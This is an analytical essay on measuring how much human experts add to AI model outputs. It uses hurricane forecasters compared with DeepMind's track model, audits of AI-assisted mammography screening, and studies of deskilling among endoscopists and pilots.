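The model's output and the final result are enough to calculate the added value, but not to explain it. The table shows average errors in miles for three imaginary forecasters who use the same model.

| Forecaster | First view, before seeing the model | Model | Final forecast | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
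| C | 60 | 50 | 44 | 6 |

Forecaster A had nothing to add and was right to adopt the model's forecast. Forecaster B also adopted it, but gave up a better forecast to do so. An agency that stored only the model's output and the final forecast couldn't tell A from B, and might decide it needed neither forecaster. Forecaster C's first forecast was worse than the model's, but C combined the two into something better than either, so judging C on unaided accuracy would also be a mistake.

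All three records are easy to lose. A hospital that updates its software may be unable to recreate what the old version would have shown. A radiologist who edits a draft report may save over the original. The expert's first view is recorded only if the expert writes it down before the model's output appears.

The National Hurricane Center (2026) publishes a database of errors in its official Atlantic forecasts going back to 1970, and its annual reports score the model guidance on the same storms. The database does not record what the forecasters thought before they saw the guidance.

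### The 2025 scores

The table shows the average error of DeepMind's model minus that of the official forecast, using the same-case figures that Cangialosi and colleagues published for 2025. Positive numbers mean the forecasters were more accurate than the model.

| Lead time | Atlantic track (nautical miles) | Eastern North Pacific track (nautical miles) | Atlantic intensity (knots) | Eastern North Pacific intensity (knots) |
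|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | −0.8 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| 24 hours | −4.7 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| 36 hours | −7.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| 48 hours | −7.8 | −2.4 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 60 hours | −11.4 | −4.7 | −0.6 | +2.7 |
| 72 hours | −14.9 | −7.3 | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| 96 hours | −2.2 | −21.1 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| 120 hours | +4.6 | −24.6 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

DeepMind's model predicted storms' tracks more accurately than the official forecasts in both oceans. In the Pacific, its advantage was clearest from 48 to 120 hours, and its four-day errors were 27% smaller than the official ones. In the Atlantic, it was more accurate at every lead time except five days.

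Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model as slightly better than the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours, but their own figures show a larger lead. From 24 hours onwards, the model's errors in miles, which are what affect people on the coast, were 15–18% smaller. The lead looks small on a graph of skill because both forecasts are far better than the baseline. At 72 hours, the baseline was off by 293.5 miles, the official forecast by 81.4 and the model by 66.5, which gives the official forecast 72% skill and the model 77%.

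On intensity, the forecasters beat the model at every lead time in the Pacific. In the Atlantic the two were close to equal.

The official Atlantic track forecasts also beat NHC's consensus aids, except at five days, when the corrected consensus, HCCA, was 6 miles better. The forecasters beat HCCA by 3.3 miles at 48 hours and by 6.0 miles at 72 hours. This is not clear evidence that people added value, because the forecasters could see DeepMind's model, which HCCA did not include. They could have gained those miles just by moving the track part of the way from HCCA towards DeepMind's forecast.

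A fixed rule could have done the same. Suppose a computer had always predicted that the storm would be halfway between HCCA's position and DeepMind's. The halfway point can't be further from the storm, on average, than the mean of the two errors. At 48 hours, the rule's average error would therefore have been at most (52.5 + 41.4) / 2, or 47.0 miles, compared with 49.2 for the official forecast. The rule would have beaten the official forecast at every lead time except perhaps four days, where this calculation is inconclusive.

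That rule relies on hindsight. When the season began, nobody knew that DeepMind's model should get half the weight, and forecasters had to work that out as the storms came. But from 2026, NHC can choose such a rule before the season, so its forecasters have a harder standard to beat.

### Rapid intensification

The forecasters' best result was on storms that strengthened quickly. Cangialosi and colleagues scored forecasts of rapid intensification for 2023 to 2025 with the critical success index, which has the same formula as the threat score for heavy rain. In both oceans, the official forecasts detected more episodes than the guidance did and had a higher score. In Atlantic cases where rapid intensification occurred or was forecast, the official forecasts also had lower wind speed errors than the models at almost every lead time. In the Pacific, some consensus aids and regional models did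 better beyond 36 hours, though on few cases.

This is good evidence that the forecasters added value to the older guidance. It is much weaker evidence about DeepMind's model, which made no live forecasts in 2023 or 2024, so a three-season comparison could not include it. The scores also appear to cover only storms that intensified rapidly at some point. If so, they leave out false alarms for storms that never did, which would favour forecasters and models that readily predict rapid intensification.

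### What NHC tells the public

In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett says checks over many storms show that the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". The interview is undated, but the March 2026 report with the 2025 scores links to it.

The claim holds for the models that NHC compared over the three seasons to 2025, including the European model, which was the best of them at forecasting Atlantic tracks. For 2025 alone, the claim is wrong about track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. It is nearly right about that year's intensity forecasts, although one of NOAA's regional hurricane models beat the official Pacific forecasts at four and five days ahead.

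The three-season comparison better supports the word "consistent," but it did not include DeepMind's model, so that model's consistency remains an open question.

No single model has yet beaten the official National Hurricane Center forecast on both track and intensity over several seasons. That is a reason for the public to follow the official forecast, but it could stop being true.

### The 2026 season so far

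The first scores for 2026 came from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. In his preliminary figures to 6 September, which combined the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track errors at five days were up to 30% lower than those of the official forecasts. The two did equally well on intensity.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Kauai in early September, shows how a model can be more accurate on average and still be hard to use. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's track errors for Lowell were well below the official forecast's. But the model's predicted position for the storm's closest approach to Hawaii jumped back and forth between runs, while NHC moved its own steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Both findings can be true, because the average error covers forecasts for every stage of the storm, and Franklin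 was looking at successive forecasts of its closest approach.

In October the forecasters relied on DeepMind's model much more openly. Hurricane Isaias, the first hurricane of the Atlantic season, came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Physics-based models had favoured a weaker, slower storm that would land further west, towards Louisiana. According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, NHC kept its forecasts close to DeepMind's from the first advisory, before the storm had a name. NHC's director, Michael Brennan, said one reason was that the AI models had been more consistent between runs than the physics-based ones.

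Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that more than three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles predicted it at least a day too late. The analysis came from HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded in June after leaving NHC. He is not a neutral judge, because he led NHC's adoption of AI models and co-wrote DeepMind's paper, but others can easily check a landfall time.

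Brennan says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that the forecasters' official prediction of Isaias's wind speeds was still more accurate than DeepMind's. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports that he put the advantage at 20–40%, and that the model did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific.

As of 16 October, DeepMind's model was still ahead of the official track forecast across all storms in both oceans, according to Franklin's preliminary figures. NHC published its full 2025 scores at the end of March 2026, so the final figures for this season are probably months away. The model has now led on track for two seasons in a row, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Neither season shows the forecasters falling behind on intensity.

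### What these scores can't show

The forecasters saw the model's output before they wrote their forecasts, so the scores compare the model with people who were using it. They don't measure how well either would do alone. Norcross (2025), in *Reflecting on hurricane season 2025*, says NHC was routinely deferring to DeepMind's model by the time of Hurricane Melissa. The more closely forecasters follow a model, the closer their measured added value comes to zero, however much they know. Brennan's team also gives Google regular feedback on the model, so some of the forecasters' expertise may now be improving the model's score, against which theirs is compared.

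There are also few storms to compare. The 2025 Atlantic comparison covers only 11, and if the model and the forecasters were equally good, the model would still beat the forecasters on at least 8 of them about one time in nine. The 2026 Atlantic season will add little because it produced ten named storms and a single hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The Pacific was much busier.

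The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. NHC's 48-hour comparison for the Atlantic includes 135 forecasts, but it issues them six hours apart, and a model that is too far west at noon will probably still be too far west at six. If the correlation between one forecast's result and the next is ρ, a rough formula for the number of independent forecasts is:

effective number = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

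With n at 135 and ρ at 0.8, the forecasts are equivalent to 15 independent ones. Suppose the gap between the two errors typically varies by 30 miles from one forecast to the next. If all 135 forecasts were independent, the average gap would be uncertain by about 5 miles either way, and DeepMind's lead of 7.8 miles would be clear. With only 15, the uncertainty would be about 15 miles, and the lead could be due to chance. The true values of ρ and the variation may be different, but correlation between forecasts would still increase the uncertainty. Comparing whole storms or pooling several seasons is safer.

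An average can also hide where the errors fall. Freedman reports Franklin's finding that DeepMind's model performed best over the 2025 season but not equally well on every storm. Franklin called it harder to use in some ways than the European model or the GFS. For NHC's own track forecasts, Cangialosi and colleagues found that the mean error is higher than the median at every lead time because a few forecasts go badly wrong. If a model is off by 40 miles in 95 cases out of 100 and by 200 miles in the other five, its average error is 48 miles. A forecaster who copies the model in the 95 cases and halves its error in the other five lowers the average only to 43 miles, but may be worth employing for those five cases. An agency should therefore report the largest errors separately.

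Finally, average error doesn't measure how useful a forecast is to the people who act on it. Brennan says forecasters provide continuity between updates and translate the forecast into the hazards people need to prepare for, such as flooding. NHC could measure part of this by asking emergency managers which decisions they changed and when.

### Why radiology is harder to score

A hospital can use the same subtraction for mammograms, but it doesn't find out for every woman whether the radiologist was right. Women the radiologist recalls have more tests, and a biopsy if necessary, within months, while those the radiologist clears usually have no further examination until they develop symptoms or attend their next screen. The MASAI trial needed two years of follow-up to count its interval cancers.

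The missing results also favour whoever made the decision. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and radiologists using a model recall 48 of them. The model alone would have flagged 44 of those 48, plus 6 other women with cancer whose flags the radiologists dismissed.

| | Cancers confirmed soon after screening | Cancers known after full follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists using the model | 48 of 48 | 48 of 60 |
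| Model alone | 44 of 48 | 50 of 60 |

In the first few months, the radiologists seem to have added four cancer detections. Follow-up shows a net loss of two, because they had dismissed the flags of six women who had cancer. The hospital can't see this earlier because nobody had a reason to biopsy those women. Real follow-up would be less complete than in the table, since some missed cancers take longer than two years to appear. Germany's PRAIM study could not yet count the cancers among women whose "safety net" warnings the radiologists had rejected.

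The informative cases are also rare. In the example, the radiologists and the model disagree on only 10 cancers, 6 that only the model would have caught and 4 that only the radiologists caught. Researchers would need nearly 200 such cancers to tell a 6-to-4 split from an even one with reasonable confidence. That would require close to 200,000 women, more than any single hospital screens in a year.

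### Audits that work

Some audits can't detect missed cancers. US regulations require mammography clinics to follow up women with positive mammograms and compare the radiologist's finding with the biopsy. This identifies false alarms, but it doesn't cover women the clinic cleared.

A better audit links every screening exam to a cancer registry, as the Norwegian researchers did, so that it includes interval cancers even if another hospital diagnoses them. If the programme has also stored the model's score and each radiologist's first opinion, the audit can show which of them would have caught each cancer. Programmes that share scanners and software can pool their counts.

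While they wait for the registry, auditors can recheck the cases most likely to contain mistakes. In the Norwegian counts, about 1 in 260 women whom consensus discussions had dismissed had an interval cancer within two years, compared with about 1 in 600 women whose mammograms both radiologists had scored as normal. A programme that uses AI could give a fresh radiologist, who should not be told which cases are which, all the cases that the model strongly flagged but colleagues dismissed, along with a small random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because the model and the radiologists may have missed the same cancers. When estimating the overall error rate, auditors have to give each case in that sample extra weight to represent the cases they did not check.

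Test sets avoid the wait because the outcomes are already known. In the UK, people who read mammograms for the national screening programme take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, in which they read sets of 60 difficult mammograms. A hospital could have its readers go through such a set twice, with the model and without it, leaving enough time between readings for them to forget the images. The set includes plenty of cancers, but readers know they are taking a test, and cancer is far more common in the set than in the clinic. The scores are therefore better for comparing readers and tracking changes than for predicting how many cancers a clinic will miss.

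### Evidence on loss of skill

Experts may add less over time because the model gets better or because they get worse. The added value falls in both cases, but a record of the experts' judgments before they see the model's output can show which has happened. If their unaided accuracy holds steady while the added value shrinks, the model has improved.

The nearest medical evidence of a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the live video. It looked at examinations that 19 doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000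 colonoscopies.

Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they began using it, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers think that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive or less motivated when it is off.

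The study could not rule out other causes, because it compared two periods without assigning doctors to use AI or not. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so doctors may have been more rushed. In the second period, the date of the examination decided whether the doctor used AI. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. Chance could explain that gap, but so could a busier clinic or a different mix of patients, either of which would also have lowered the rate without AI.

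Even if AI caused the whole fall, three months is a short time for doctors with that much experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect the AI's marks. That would matter just as much to patients, but it should be easier to reverse. Measuring the same doctors again after several weeks without AI would help distinguish the two explanations.

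Colonoscopy also differs from radiology in that the doctor steers the camera and can miss an adenoma by never pointing it at the right fold of bowel, whereas a mammogram shows the radiologist the whole image at once. But attention matters in both, and the UK readers whom Taib and colleagues tested also missed more cancers when the software had not marked them. That effect occurred while the software was on, and nobody has yet shown that radiologists read worse without AI after years of using it.

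A hospital would struggle to notice such a decline from its daily work. If a radiologist reads 3,000 mammograms a year, about 25 are from women with cancer, including cancers found only later. If the radiologist's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, they would miss two or three more cancers a year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testing radiologists on a set of mammograms with many cancers would reveal the decline sooner, provided the hospital had also measured their performance before it introduced the AI. Radiologists who trained with AI from the start have no such baseline.

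Weather agencies don't measure forecasters' unaided skill either. Snellman warned in 1977 that forecasters would lose their skill if they relied on automated guidance. Official forecasts have improved enormously since then, but they include that guidance, so their scores could have improved even if forecasters' unaided skill had declined for decades.

### Practising without the model

Airlines have had longer to study the problem. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned down or off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument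 had failed.

If radiologists are like experts in other fields, they will probably lose the habit of searching the whole image or doubting a "normal" result before they lose the ability to see a tumour. Practice should therefore involve complete cases, from the first look to the decision.

Ordinary clinical work doesn't provide enough evidence of whether a radiologist still adds value. A radiologist who read a random 5% of screening mammograms without AI would see only about one cancer a year in them, and those women might get a worse reading. Testing radiologists on old mammograms with known outcomes avoids that risk. A set of 60 with 20 cancers would show a radiologist nearly as many cancers as a year in the clinic.

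Forecasters can do the same with past storms. Brown's exercise for one NHC forecast cycle starts with aircraft and satellite reports that disagree about the storm's position and strength. A trainer could stop there and ask for an analysis before revealing any guidance. According to The Straits Times, Brown thinks algorithms don't do the work of judging a storm's current structure from live data, so that skill is a sensible one to protect. The trainer should use obscure storms, because hurricane forecasters will remember the track of a storm like Melissa.

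Practice of this kind gives a hospital or an agency people who can work when the model fails to run, and a regular measure of their skill. It doesn't teach them to notice when a running model is wrong, which requires cases where they see the model's output, some of it mistaken, and then learn the outcome. Practice also can't keep experts ahead of a model that improves every year. A forecaster who works out tracks by hand every week will stay competent at it but, based on the 2025 figures, will almost certainly do worse than DeepMind's model.
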